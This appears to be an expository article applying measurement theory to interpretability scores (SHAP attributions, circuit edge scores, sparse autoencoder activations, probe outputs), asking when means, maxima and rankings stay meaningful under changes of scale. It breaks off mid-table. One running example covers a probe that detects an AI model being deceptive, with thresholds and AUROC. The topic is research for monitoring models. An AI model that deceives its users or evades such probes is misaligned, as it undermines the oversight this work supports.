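# When averages, maxima and rankings of interpretability scores are meaningful

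## What interpretability scores are and how they are summarised

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they produce their outputs. Many interpretability methods take a model and some text and produce a number for each word, each part of the model, or each combination of the two. Each number describes one part of one model at one point in one text, but researchers usually want broader conclusions, such as that a component matters for a task, that one input matters more than another, or that a model was being deceptive in a conversation. To reach these conclusions, they average the numbers, take their maximum or rank them. Whether the resulting conclusion holds depends partly on what the numbers represent. Measurement theory, the study of how numbers can represent facts about objects, offers a test for this part of the question.

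### What the methods measure

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. At each of its layers, the model holds one vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, for each token position. This vector is the model's internal state at that position and layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as a running total. The state starts as a vector that stands for the token, and each layer adds the outputs of attention heads, which move information between positions, and multilayer perceptrons, which transform each position separately. A text of 50 tokens in a model with 30 layers gives 1,500 such vectors, too many to inspect one by one. Interpretability methods turn these vectors, or the outputs they lead to, into scores.

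One family of scores, attributions, measures how much an input feature or a model component contributed to one output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the version for inputs as a vector that distributes credit or blame for a single prediction among the input features. Every such method also fixes a reference input for comparison. In *Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, a tutorial for the Python library shapiq, the model is a classifier that rates how positive a sentence is, and the reference is the same sentence with all its tokens masked. For a sentence of six tokens, the attributions are, in order, 0.043, 0.137, 0.147, −0.019, 0.156 and 0.008. The fourth token lowered the rating slightly and the others raised it. The attributions add up to 0.47, the difference between the classifier's output on the full sentence and on the masked one.

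These six numbers are Shapley values, which the widely used method SHAP is based on. A token's SHAP value is a weighted average, over every subset of the other tokens, of how much the output changes when the token is added to that subset. Whoever computes it must define what "without the token" means. For ordinary numerical inputs, the missing value might be replaced with zero, the population mean or a random draw from the training data. According to Sarpong and Commey, the definition of absence is often the most consequential choice in this kind of attribution.

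Attribution also works on the inside of a model. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for a given behaviour, and to find one they score the connections, or edges. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, use prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which a competent model should complete with a number above 41. Each prompt has a twin in which the first year ends in 01, so that almost any completion is valid. Patching an edge means running the model on the original prompt while replacing the value that passes along that edge with its value from the twin. If $M$ is some measure of the output, here the difference in probability between valid and invalid years, the score of edge $e$ on prompt $x$ with twin $x'$ is

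$$g(e) = M(x \mid e = e_{x'}) - M(x).$$

A large change in either direction means the behaviour depends on that edge. Patching every edge separately takes a long time, so a method called edge attribution patching estimates the scores from gradients instead.

Feature activations make up another family. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the internal state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary:

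$$h \approx b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m.$$

Here $h$ is the state, $b$ a constant vector, $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $z_i$ its activation. Training pushes most of the $z_i$ to exactly zero. Some designs enforce this by keeping only the $k$ largest activations at each position, with $k$ commonly between 32 and 150. Researchers hope that each feature with a nonzero activation corresponds to one concept. Barez and colleagues illustrate the ideal with a neuron whose activation is large wherever the word "blue" occurs and close to zero elsewhere. A sparse autoencoder feature like this might have activations of 0, 6.2 and 0 on the phrase "the blue door".

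The remaining family is probe outputs. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a chosen concept from the internal state. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained one for deception on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They cut the last five words from each of 306 true statements and presented the rest as the assistant's words twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. In one pair, the fragment is "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". Both versions are 56 tokens long, but the probe scores only the seven in the fragment, because the instruction contains the word "honest" or "deceptive" and would reveal which version it is. In the simplest variant, the probe is a direction, calculated as the average internal state over the deceptive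 versions minus the average over the honest ones. A token's score is the projection of its internal state onto that direction, and the text's score is the mean over the seven tokens.

### One table, many summaries

All these numbers fit into a table whose entry $s(x, t, c)$ is the score of component or concept $c$ at position $t$ of input $x$. For a sparse autoencoder, the table has an entry for each feature at each token of each text. A probe has only one concept, so its table has two axes, texts and tokens. A model that predicts from a spreadsheet has no token positions, so its SHAP values form a matrix with one row per case and one column per variable. The common summaries each remove one or more axes.

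| Summary | Axes it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | Inputs | One number per input variable |
| Edge score for a whole task | Positions and inputs | One number per edge |
| Mean probe score | Positions | One number per text |
| Top activating examples | Positions and inputs, apart from the largest entries | A few passages per feature |

Averaging is close to a default. The documentation for SHAP's *bar plot* uses a model that predicts from census data whether an adult earned more than $50,000 a year. The plotting function draws the explanation for one person when given one row of the matrix. When given the whole matrix, it draws the mean absolute value of each column as that variable's global importance. Users can change the averaging setting. In SHAP's *heatmap plot*, one extra argument sorts the variables by their maximum absolute value instead.

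*$\phi$-Table* (2025) describes a ranking by average magnitude as the common format for global SHAP explanations, and applied work supports this. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026), a study of drug-delivery particles that reach organs other than the liver, computes mean absolute SHAP values over held-out samples for three different models and merges the results into one consensus ranking, which no longer shows how the models differ. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) turns the averages into percentages and compares the rankings that different explanation methods produce, with the caveat that agreement between global rankings does not establish agreement on individual cases. Two score matrices can have the same column averages even if their rows, which hold the scores for individual cases, are quite different.

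Circuit discovery usually ends by ranking scores and applying a cutoff. The version of edge attribution patching in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) sorts all edges by absolute score and keeps the top $k$ as the circuit. This requires a single score per edge, which means first combining each edge's scores over positions and prompts. Combining them is harder when prompts differ in length, because the fifth token of one may play a different role from the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues therefore group tokens by role, so that "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. They sum an edge's scores within each role, then average the sums over the prompts.

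Researchers more often look at a sparse autoencoder feature's highest activations than at its average. A person or another language model reads the passages where the feature is most active and proposes a label for what it represents. This ignores the rest of the distribution, including passages where the feature is weakly active. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, class a label based only on selected activating examples as weak evidence. They ask for predictions about unseen text, including text on which the feature should be inactive.

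The six attributions from the sentiment example have a mean of 0.079, a mean absolute value of 0.085 and a maximum of 0.156. The one negative attribution offsets part of the others in the mean, while the mean absolute value counts only its size. The maximum depends on a single token. A second sentence could easily score higher than this one on one of the three summaries and lower on another.

### Logits, thresholds and error rates

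Scores also come in different units, even for the same model. A classifier or language model computes a raw output, called a logit, for each option, then converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two options, the difference between the logits is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is often called the logit too. In SHAP's *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification*, a classifier gives one text a probability of 0.924 of being positive and another a probability of 0.982. On the logit scale these are 2.50 and 3.98, so they differ by 1.48 logits, or about 6 percentage points. Starting from 50%, the same increase in logits would raise the probability to 81%. The conversion keeps the order of any two outputs but changes the distances between them. An attribution method can divide up either quantity,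 and SHAP's example for text converts the classifier's probabilities to logits before assigning credit to tokens.

To turn scores into decisions, a system uses a threshold and raises an alarm on every text that scores above it. Suppose a deception probe gives four deceptive texts the scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest texts the scores 0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The true-positive rate is the share of deceptive texts that set off the alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest texts that do.

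| Threshold | Deceptive texts above it | Honest texts above it | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 | 100% | 60% |

Lowering the threshold catches more deception but also raises more false alarms for honest users. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold, so it summarises the probe without depending on any one threshold. It equals the probability that a random deceptive text scores above a random honest one, with ties counted as half. The example has 20 pairs of deceptive and honest texts. The deceptive text scores higher in 15 of them and ties in one, so the AUROC is 15.5/20, or 0.775. A perfect probe would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5 on average.

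The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 10 to all nine scores would leave it at 0.775, but a threshold of 0.55 would then flag every text. Bajwa and Poesio therefore use the AUROC to compare probes of different kinds. One of their two training methods produces scores centred on zero and the other does not, so no single threshold is equivalent for both.

### Twice as hot, and hotter on average

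Temperature is a familiar example of the same issue. 20 °C is twice 10 °C numerically, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, which gave psychology its standard classification of scales, Stevens (1946) attributes this to the zero point, which is set by convention on both scales. Stevens concludes that it is meaningless to call one value twice another on such scales.

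In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) count a numerical statement as meaningful only if it keeps its truth value under every permissible change of scale. They grant that "twice as hot in Celsius" is a definite claim, but point out that it concerns the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of units. If the choice were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment could tell the Celsius scale from the Fahrenheit scale, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd.

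Many statements about temperature are true or false regardless of the scale used. Suppes and Zinnes give the example that the mean maximum temperature in January exceeds the mean in February. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies each day's figure by 1.8 and adds 32. This does the same to both monthly means, so the month with the higher mean still has the higher mean.

The January statement compares two means safely because a single conversion applies to every day of both months. "This component matters more on average" also compares two means, but it loses that protection if the legitimate alternatives to the scores include a curved conversion, like the one from logits to probabilities, or a separate unit for each component. The common practice of averaging absolute values adds another condition, because it treats zero as special. Suppose one town has two days at −10 °C and 10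 °C, and another has two days at 5 °C. The mean absolute temperature is 10 in the first town and 5 in the second, but in Fahrenheit the figures are 32 and 41, which reverses the order. Whether a claim about average importance belongs with "hotter on average" or with "twice as hot" therefore depends on which changes of scale the scores allow, and on whether a change to one component's scores must apply to all the others.

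## Which summaries survive a change of scale

The legitimate conversions for temperature are well known, but for a new score someone has to work them out from what the score represents. The representational theory of measurement, which behavioural scientists and mathematicians developed mostly in the second half of the twentieth century, describes how to do this. It begins with comparisons that need no numbers, such as which of two objects is heavier.

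### From comparisons to numbers

Suppes and Zinnes call this starting point an empirical relational system, meaning a set of things together with the relations among them. One of their examples is the set of all living people with the relation "was born before". Another is a set of sounds with a listener's judgements of which pairs differ more in pitch. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe such a system as a drastic reduction of the whole experiment that keeps the stimuli, the responses and some relations between them but drops details such as the lighting.

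To measure is then to find a function $f$ that gives each thing a number and turns relations among the things into ordinary relations among numbers. For weight, write $a \succsim b$ when $a$ is at least as heavy as $b$ on a pan balance, and $a \circ b$ for $a$ and $b$ together in one pan. The function must satisfy

$$a \succsim b \iff f(a) \ge f(b), \qquad f(a \circ b) = f(a) + f(b).$$

A representation theorem lists conditions under which such a function exists. For example, the comparisons must be transitive, and adding the same object to both pans must never change which side goes down. These conditions are claims about objects and balances, so an experiment could refute them.

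A uniqueness theorem then identifies every other function that would represent the weights equally well. Luce and Suppes give a short proof for a set of objects that all balance one another. The function $f$ assigns the same number, $f(a)$, to each object, and because weights add, it assigns $n f(a)$ to a pile of $n$ objects. Any other such function $f^*$ assigns $n f^*(a)$ to the same pile. The ratio of the two values is $f(a)/f^*(a)$ for every pile, so $f^*$ differs from $f$ only by a constant factor, as pounds differ from kilograms.

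The admissible transformations are the functions that convert one successful representation into another, and they depend on which relations the numbers have to represent. Suppose people could compare rods only by laying them side by side, and never joined two rods end to end. Then 1, 2 and 3 would serve equally well as 1, 50 and 51 as lengths for three rods, and any increasing function would be admissible. If the length of two joined rods also has to equal the sum of their lengths, only a change of unit is admissible. Using addition here is itself a convention, since one could record the square of every length and combine the squares by a more complicated rule. A scale type therefore follows from a claim about which facts the numbers represent and how, and can't be determined from the numbers alone.

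In 1946, before anyone had stated the general theory in this form, Stevens sorted scales by their admissible transformations and paired each type with the statistics appropriate to it.

| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Example | Statistics added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers of football players | Number of cases, mode |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Median, percentiles |
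| Interval | $x \mapsto rx + s$ with $r > 0$ | Celsius temperature, calendar dates | Mean, standard deviation, correlations |
| Ratio | $x \mapsto rx$ with $r > 0$ | Length, weight | Coefficient of variation |

Each type allows fewer transformations than the one above it, so a statistic that is meaningful for one type is also meaningful for every type below it. Suppes and Zinnes add a stricter type, the absolute scale, for counts. If there are seven people in a room, seven is the only correct count.

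Stevens chose the statistics in the table for their invariance, which takes more than one form. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, keeps its value when the unit changes. The median's value can change, but the case at the median stays there when any increasing function is applied to the scores, while a case at the mean stays there only under linear functions.

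Suppes and Zinnes applied the test to statements instead of statistics. A statement is meaningful exactly when no admissible transformation changes its truth value. Whether addition is acceptable on a given scale therefore depends on the rest of the statement. For example, the claim that the maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than that of a third day is true for readings of 1, 2 and 2 degrees, since 3 exceeds 2. Lowering every reading by 1 makes it false, since 0 + 1 does not exceed 1. Comparing the mean temperatures of two months also involves addition, but is meaningful.

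*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates Stevens's original rule that one should use only statistics that do not vary between legitimate representations. Statisticians have argued about that advice for decades. The results below hold whichever side is right, because they concern only which comparisons can switch between true and false when the scale changes.

### Means and order statistics on a common scale

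Suppose components A and B have scores on a common scale, so that one transformation applies to all of them. On an interval scale it has the form $x \mapsto rx + s$, with $r$ positive. For $n$ scores with mean $\bar{x}$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r x_i + s) = r\bar{x} + s.$$

As with the monthly temperatures, the larger mean stays larger. This holds even if A has more scores than B, because the formula for the new mean does not include the number of scores. A sum changes to $r\sum x_i + ns$, which depends on $n$, so a change of scale can reverse the order of two sums. Four scores of 3 total 12 and ten scores of 1 total 10, but after adding 1 to every score, the totals are 16 and 20.

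Comparisons of means also fail on an ordinal scale. If A has the scores (1, 1, 10) and B has the scores (3, 3, 3), A has the higher mean, 4 against 3. Taking the natural logarithm of every score changes A's scores to (0, 0, 2.30), with a mean of 0.77, and B's scores all to 1.10, so B then has the higher mean. The logarithm is an increasing function, so the six scores stay in the same order. If the scores represent only that order, there is no reason to prefer either version, so "A has the higher mean" is not meaningful.

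Changing the codes on a scale can also reverse the order of two means even when no formula relates the old codes to the new ones. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, mentions an air quality scale with 1 for unhealthy, 3 for acceptable, 4 for good and 5 for excellent, and remarks that the codes 1, 7, 8, 15 and 23 would work just as well as 1 to 5. Suppose one city has an unhealthy day and an excellent day, and another has an acceptable day and a good one. Their means are 3 and 3.5 with the usual codes, but 12 and 11.5 with the alternative codes.

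Order statistics, by contrast, commute with increasing functions. An order statistic is the $k$-th smallest of a set of scores, so the minimum, the maximum and the median of an odd number of scores all qualify. If $x_{(1)} \le x_{(2)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ and $f$ is increasing, then $f(x_{(1)}) \le f(x_{(2)}) \le \dots \le f(x_{(n)})$, so the $k$-th smallest transformed score is $f(x_{(k)})$. Transforming the scores and then taking the maximum therefore gives the same result as taking the maximum and then transforming it, and A's maximum exceeds B's after the transformation exactly when it did before. In the example with logarithms, A has the higher maximum and B the higher median, both before and after the transformation.

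When the number of scores is even, a change of scale can reverse which of two sets has the higher median, because the median is usually the average of the middle two scores. For example, the median of (1, 1, 9, 9) is 5 and the median of (4, 4, 4, 4) is 4, but after taking natural logarithms the medians are 1.10 and 1.39. Taking the lower of the two middle scores avoids the problem. Stevens objected on similar grounds to percentiles computed by interpolating between values on an ordinal scale.

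Means commute only with functions whose graph is a straight line. To see why, suppose that an increasing function $f$ satisfies

$$f\left(\frac{x+y}{2}\right) = \frac{f(x)+f(y)}{2}$$

for every $x$ and $y$. Draw a straight line through the graph of $f$ at two points. By the equation, the graph meets the line halfway between them, then halfway along each half, and so on at every point that repeated halving reaches. Any other point lies between two of these, as close together as one likes, and since $f$ is increasing, its graph has no room to leave the line. So $f(x) = rx + s$. Every other increasing function breaks the equation for some $x$ and $y$. In that case a component with the scores $x$ and $y$ has the same mean as one that scores $(x+y)/2$ twice, but loses the tie once $f$ has transformed the scores.

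Some comparisons of means are still meaningful on an ordinal scale, because no increasing transformation can change the order of the means. This is the case if A and B have equally many scores and, when each list is sorted from smallest to largest, A's score is at least as high as B's in every place and higher in at least one. Any increasing transformation preserves these comparisons, so A keeps the higher mean. For example, if A's scores are (2, 4, 10) and B's are (1, 4, 7), no such transformation can put B ahead.

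If instead A has the higher mean but B leads in the $k$-th place, a reversal is always possible. A function that squeezes scores towards 0 below a cut-off between the two $k$-th scores, and towards 1 above it, gives B the higher mean, because more of B's scores than A's lie above the cut-off. For example, A = (1, 1, 10) has a higher mean than B = (3, 3, 3), but B leads in two of the three places. Statisticians call it stochastic dominance when one side leads or ties in every place, and anyone with the table of scores can check for it.

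One might still hope for a summary that draws on all the scores, as the mean does, and keeps its verdicts under every increasing transformation. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, collect the theorems that rule this out. Let $F$ be a summary of $n$ scores on a common ordinal scale, and require that

$$F(x_1,\dots,x_n) \le F(x'_1,\dots,x'_n) \iff F(\phi(x_1),\dots,\phi(x_n)) \le F(\phi(x'_1),\dots,\phi(x'_n))$$

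for every increasing function $\phi$ from the range of possible scores onto itself. Suppose also that $F$ is continuous, treats all inputs alike, and returns $x$ when every score is $x$. Then $F$ is an order statistic. If the range of possible scores is an open interval, the theorem also holds with a different condition in place of continuity, namely that $F$ never falls when a score rises.

A small example shows why $F$ cannot return a compromise between two different scores. Suppose $F(3, 5) = 4$. Since $F(4, 4)$ is also 4, the two pairs tie. Now apply an increasing function that leaves 3 and 5 fixed but moves 4 to 4.5. The pairs must still tie, so $F(3, 5)$ must equal $F(4.5, 4.5)$, which is 4.5. This contradicts the assumption that $F(3, 5) = 4$. If the scores range over an open interval, the same argument rules out every value except 3 and 5.

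Without the other conditions, some summaries that are not order statistics also keep their comparisons under every increasing transformation. One is the mode, or most frequent score, which is not continuous and can fall when a score rises. Marichal and Mesiar also find combinations of minima and maxima, such as $\max(x_1, \min(x_2, x_3))$, when the summary need not treat all inputs alike.

### Separate scales for separate inputs

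So far, the same transformation has applied to all the scores. Suppose instead that each input has its own scale, so that a transformation can change every component's score on input 1 without changing the scores on input 2. Let component A score 2 on input 1 and 1 on input 2, and let component B score 1 on input 1 and 3 on input 2.

| Change on input 1 | A | B | Arithmetic means | Geometric means | Maxima |
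|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 1.5 < 2 | 1.41 < 1.73 | 2 < 3 |
| Multiply by 10 | (20, 1) | (10, 3) | 10.5 > 6.5 | 4.47 < 5.48 | 20 > 10 |
| Add 10 | (12, 1) | (11, 3) | 6.5 < 7 | 3.46 < 5.74 | 12 > 11 |

Multiplying the scores on input 1 by 10 reverses the order of the arithmetic means, because input 1 now dominates both of them. The geometric mean, which is the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ scores, keeps B ahead. If each input $i$ has its own factor $r_i$, then

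$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i x_i\right)^{1/n} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right)^{1/n}\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} x_i\right)^{1/n}.$$

The factor in front is the same for every component, so it does not affect their order. Marichal and Mesiar report that when non-negative scores have independent ratio scales and the summary must also lie on a ratio scale, the continuous solutions are exactly the products of powers, $a\,x_1^{c_1} x_2^{c_2}\cdots x_n^{c_n}$ with $a$ positive. If such a summary also treats all inputs alike and returns $x$ when every score is $x$, then $a = 1$ and every exponent is $1/n$, so it is the geometric mean.

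The geometric mean is zero if any score is zero and can be undefined if any score is negative, which makes it awkward for attributions that take both signs and for feature activations that are mostly zero. It also fails on a common interval scale, because adding the same constant to every score can reverse a comparison. The scores (1, 9) have a geometric mean of 3, below the 4 of (4, 4), but adding 10 to every score changes the geometric means to 14.5 and 14.

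In the bottom row of the table, adding 10 on input 1 adds 5 to both arithmetic means, so their order stays the same. Each input can have its own zero point without affecting the order of arithmetic means, as long as all inputs share a unit. Luce and Suppes describe a method that produces such scores, additive conjoint measurement, which measures two factors at once from their joint effect, for instance how the size of a reward and the delay before it together determine a preference. The method assigns a number to each size and each delay, and the sum of the two numbers orders the combinations. The numbers for size and delay share a unit, but each set has its own arbitrary zero.

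The order of the maxima reverses in both altered rows, so taking a maximum is not generally safer than taking a mean. The order stays the same under a curved transformation applied to every score, but it can change when one input's scores move relative to another's.

If each input has an independent ordinal scale, hardly any summary survives a change of scale. For scores on an open interval, Marichal and Mesiar prove, with no further conditions, that if a summary's comparisons stay the same under every separate increasing transformation of each input's scores, the summary is either constant or depends on only one input's score. For other intervals, the same conclusion holds for continuous summaries. A summary of two or more inputs that treats them all alike must therefore be constant.

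That last claim has a short proof for two inputs with scores on an open interval. Say that two components conflict if one scores higher on input 1 and the other scores higher on input 2, like (2, 1) and (1, 3). Separate increasing transformations of the two inputs' scores can turn any conflicting pair into any other, so the same outcome must hold for every conflicting pair: the component that leads on input 1 always ranks higher, the one that leads on input 2 always ranks higher, or the two always tie. If swapping the inputs never changes the summary, then (2, 1) and (1, 2) tie, so every conflicting pair ties. But any two components both conflict with some third set of scores that is very low on input 1 and very high on input 2. Both tie with it, so they tie with each other, and every component receives the same value.

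Fewer comparisons are meaningful when each component has its own unit than when each input does. If components A and B have separate units, multiplying all of A's scores by 10 can put A ahead of B on the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the maximum, and dividing them by 10 can put A behind on all three. Comparing the sizes of the two components' scores is therefore not meaningful. Statements about one component are still meaningful, such as that A's mean is higher on one set of inputs than on another. So are statements that only compare scores with zero, such as that A is nonzero on a larger share of inputs than B.

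### Averaging ranks

Ranks seem to avoid these problems. A component's rank on an input depends only on the order of the components' scores there, so no increasing transformation of those scores can change it, even if the transformation differs from input to input. The component's average rank over inputs is therefore unchanged too. This is compatible with the theorem on independent ordinal scales because the theorem covers summaries that use only a component's own scores, while a rank also depends on the scores of the other components.

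Averaging ranks assumes that successive ranks are equally far apart. It counts a move from first to second place as equal to a move from ninth to tenth, whatever the scores were. Stevens assigns the rank-order correlation to interval scales because it makes the same assumption, although people usually consider it suitable for ordinal data.

The gaps between ranks also depend on which components are ranked. Suppose A scores higher than B on inputs 1 to 3 and lower on inputs 4 and 5. With rank 1 for the highest score, A's average rank is $(1+1+1+2+2)/5 = 1.4$ and B's is $(2+2+2+1+1)/5 = 1.6$, so A ranks ahead. Adding a component C that comes last on inputs 1 to 3 and falls between B and A on inputs 4 and 5 raises A's average rank to $(1+1+1+3+3)/5 = 1.8$ and leaves B's at 1.6, so B now ranks ahead of A, even though neither component's scores have changed.

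| | Order on inputs 1–3 | Order on inputs 4–5 | Average rank of A | Average rank of B | Average rank of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without C | A, B | B, A | 1.4 | 1.6 | – |
| With C | A, B, C | B, C, A | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

B is now ahead of A, although neither component's score has changed on any input. C does not outscore B on any input and has the worst average of the three. It changes the order only because it lies between B and A on two inputs, which widens the gap there from one rank to two. The Borda count, an election method that converts voters' rankings into points, has the same weakness. In practice, the order of A and B could depend on whether someone removed a redundant variable before computing the ranking.

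Counting the inputs on which one component outscores another avoids this dependence. A outscores B on three of the five inputs with or without C, and no increasing transformation of any input's scores changes that count. But the results may not form a ranking. Suppose the components rank A, B, C on one input, B, C, A on a second, and C, A, B on a third. Then A outscores B on two of the three inputs, B outscores C on two, and C outscores A on two.

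### The comparisons side by side

In the table below, "yes" means that the statement "A has a higher value than B" is meaningful for every set of scores, and "no" means that for some scores an admissible transformation can change whether the statement is true. Except in the row on unequal numbers of scores, A and B are scored on the same inputs. In the three columns on the right, each input has its own zero, unit or ordinal scale, shared by all components.

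| Basis of comparison | Common ordinal scale | Common interval scale | Common ratio scale | Shared unit, own zero per input | Own ratio scale per input | Own ordinal scale per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Sum of unequal numbers of scores | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mean absolute value | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Geometric mean of positive scores | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
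| Maximum, minimum, or median of an odd number | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Average rank in a fixed set of components | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score on one chosen input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The method's definition of a score determines which column applies, whether the score is an attribution, a feature activation or a probe output. A "no" in that column rules out the conclusion unless it holds for the particular scores under every permitted rescaling. For example, if one group's scores stochastically dominate another's on a common ordinal scale, every order-preserving rescaling leaves the same group with the higher mean.

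Passing the test establishes much less than failing it. Suppes and Zinnes concede in a footnote that their definition may give only a necessary condition for meaningfulness. In classical mechanics, for example, one might also require that a statement keep its truth value in a coordinate system that moves at uniform velocity. A comparison can also pass the test and be uninformative. Comparing the minimum activations of two sparse autoencoder features is legitimate on any common scale, but nearly every feature is zero on some token, so the result is almost always a tie. The score on one chosen input passes in every column of the table but ignores all the other inputs.

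## Objections to choosing statistics by scale type

Critics have objected to Stevens's rule since the early 1950s, mostly because it forbids calculations that seem to work. Their arguments concern arithmetic, what measurement is for, and how anyone could know the scale type of real data.

### Football numbers

In 1953 the psychometrician Frederic Lord published a parable about the numbers on football shirts. A machine hands out the numbers, and one team suspects tampering because its numbers are so low. A statistician averages them and tests whether a fair machine would be likely to produce such a low mean. Shirt numbers only tell players apart, so they form a nominal scale, for which Stevens's table does not include a mean. The statistician uses the mean anyway, on the grounds that the arithmetic is the same whatever the numbers stand for.

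The objection is correct about the arithmetic. The chance that a fair machine produces a mean below some value depends only on which numbers are in the machine and how it draws them, not on anything about the players. *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) quotes Marcus-Roberts and Roberts, who accept that the scale does not affect whether a statistical test is appropriate. But they add that anyone who wants to learn something basic about a population, rather than about an accident of the scale, should test only meaningful hypotheses.

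The validity of a calculation is therefore separate from the validity of a conclusion about an attribute. If the statistician had concluded that the team's players were worse than average, exchanging shirts could have reversed the verdict, but the conclusion was about the machine. Scholten and Borsboom reanalysed the parable in 2009. *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2022) summarises their finding that the means measure the machine's bias, an attribute that does support an interval scale. Lord's example therefore follows the rule it was supposed to refute. The team was complaining about the numerals themselves, so relabelling the shirts would change the facts in dispute and not just their representation.

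### Measurement as prediction

Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, traces much of the dispute to two different ideas of measurement. In representational measurement, numbers are assigned to match relations among objects. In operational measurement, the procedure defines the quantity, so a score is whatever the procedure produces. Hand compares this disagreement to the one over how to interpret probability. The purpose of representational measurement is understanding, while that of operational measurement is prediction, which can succeed without understanding.

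The operational view permits averaging ratings on a ten-point pain scale when the mean is a useful predictor. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, points out that a patient whose rating falls from eight to four is in less pain, but not necessarily half as much. Even so, if a ward's mean rating on Monday predicts how much painkiller it will use on Tuesday, the hospital can order supplies by the mean, whatever the ratings represent. If someone suggests squaring the ratings first, the hospital can try both versions and keep the one that predicts better.

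In exchange, the hospital gives up conclusions about pain itself. It cannot infer from a higher mean that one ward's patients suffer more, because the steps between ratings may be unequal. Nor can it assume that two questionnaires measure the same thing, since each procedure defines its own quantity. The score can also stop predicting well when people start to act on it. Hand warns that even a precise, well-defined proxy may distort the objectives when an organisation uses it for control, and gives school league tables as an example.

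Hand concludes that the two theories usually apply in different domains, which prevents most apparent contradictions in practice. A problem arises when someone justifies a score by its predictions and then uses it to describe an underlying attribute. For example, a score that predicts a model's errors well could justify sending some of the model's answers to a human reviewer, but that would not show that a doubled score means twice as much of anything inside the model.

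### Data without a label

A more practical complaint is that Stevens's types are too coarse and data rarely come labelled with one. Hand cites a study of statistical consulting by van den Berg, who found less agreement about measurement level than about any other aspect. Statisticians have also proposed other classifications, such as Mosteller and Tukey's division into grades, ranks, counted fractions, counts, amounts and balances.

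Flach (2019), in *Performance Evaluation in Machine Learning*, notes that proportions such as a classifier's accuracy have a fixed maximum as well as a fixed minimum, which Stevens's scale types do not provide for. Two classifiers can be meaningfully compared by the ratio of their correct answers or by the ratio of their errors. Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% halves the errors but increases the correct answers by only about 1%. The choice between the two ratios depends on whether errors or successes matter more.

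Other data fit a type only approximately, or only for some questions. Moffat points out that the ten years from 2001 contain 3,652 days and the next ten contain 3,653, so calendar years are not quite equal intervals. Many computers record time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. This is a ratio scale for someone interested in the time elapsed since then, but only an interval scale for someone who considers the starting date arbitrary.

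These objections don't defeat the criterion, because it requires only the set of admissible transformations, which may fall between two of Stevens's four types. If nobody knows the set, researchers can still check how much a conclusion depends on it. Robertson suggested in 2006 that they try several transformations of their scores. A conclusion that holds under all of them is robust. If it is easy to find a transformation that reverses the conclusion, the different versions of the scores may be measuring different things.

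### The dispute over search-quality scores

Robertson wrote about information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, and researchers there have since argued about the criterion in more detail than anyone else in computing. They usually compare search systems by running them on test queries, called topics, scoring each list of results and averaging the scores. One popular score, the reciprocal rank, is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document, or 0 if the list has none.

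In a two-topic example from Ferrante and colleagues, system A puts its first relevant document in position 1 on one topic and position 4 on the other, while system B puts its first in position 2 on both.

| | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions of first relevant document | 1 and 4 | 2 and 2 | – |
| Mean position (lower is better) | 2.5 | 2 | B |
| Mean reciprocal rank (higher is better) | 0.625 | 0.5 | A |

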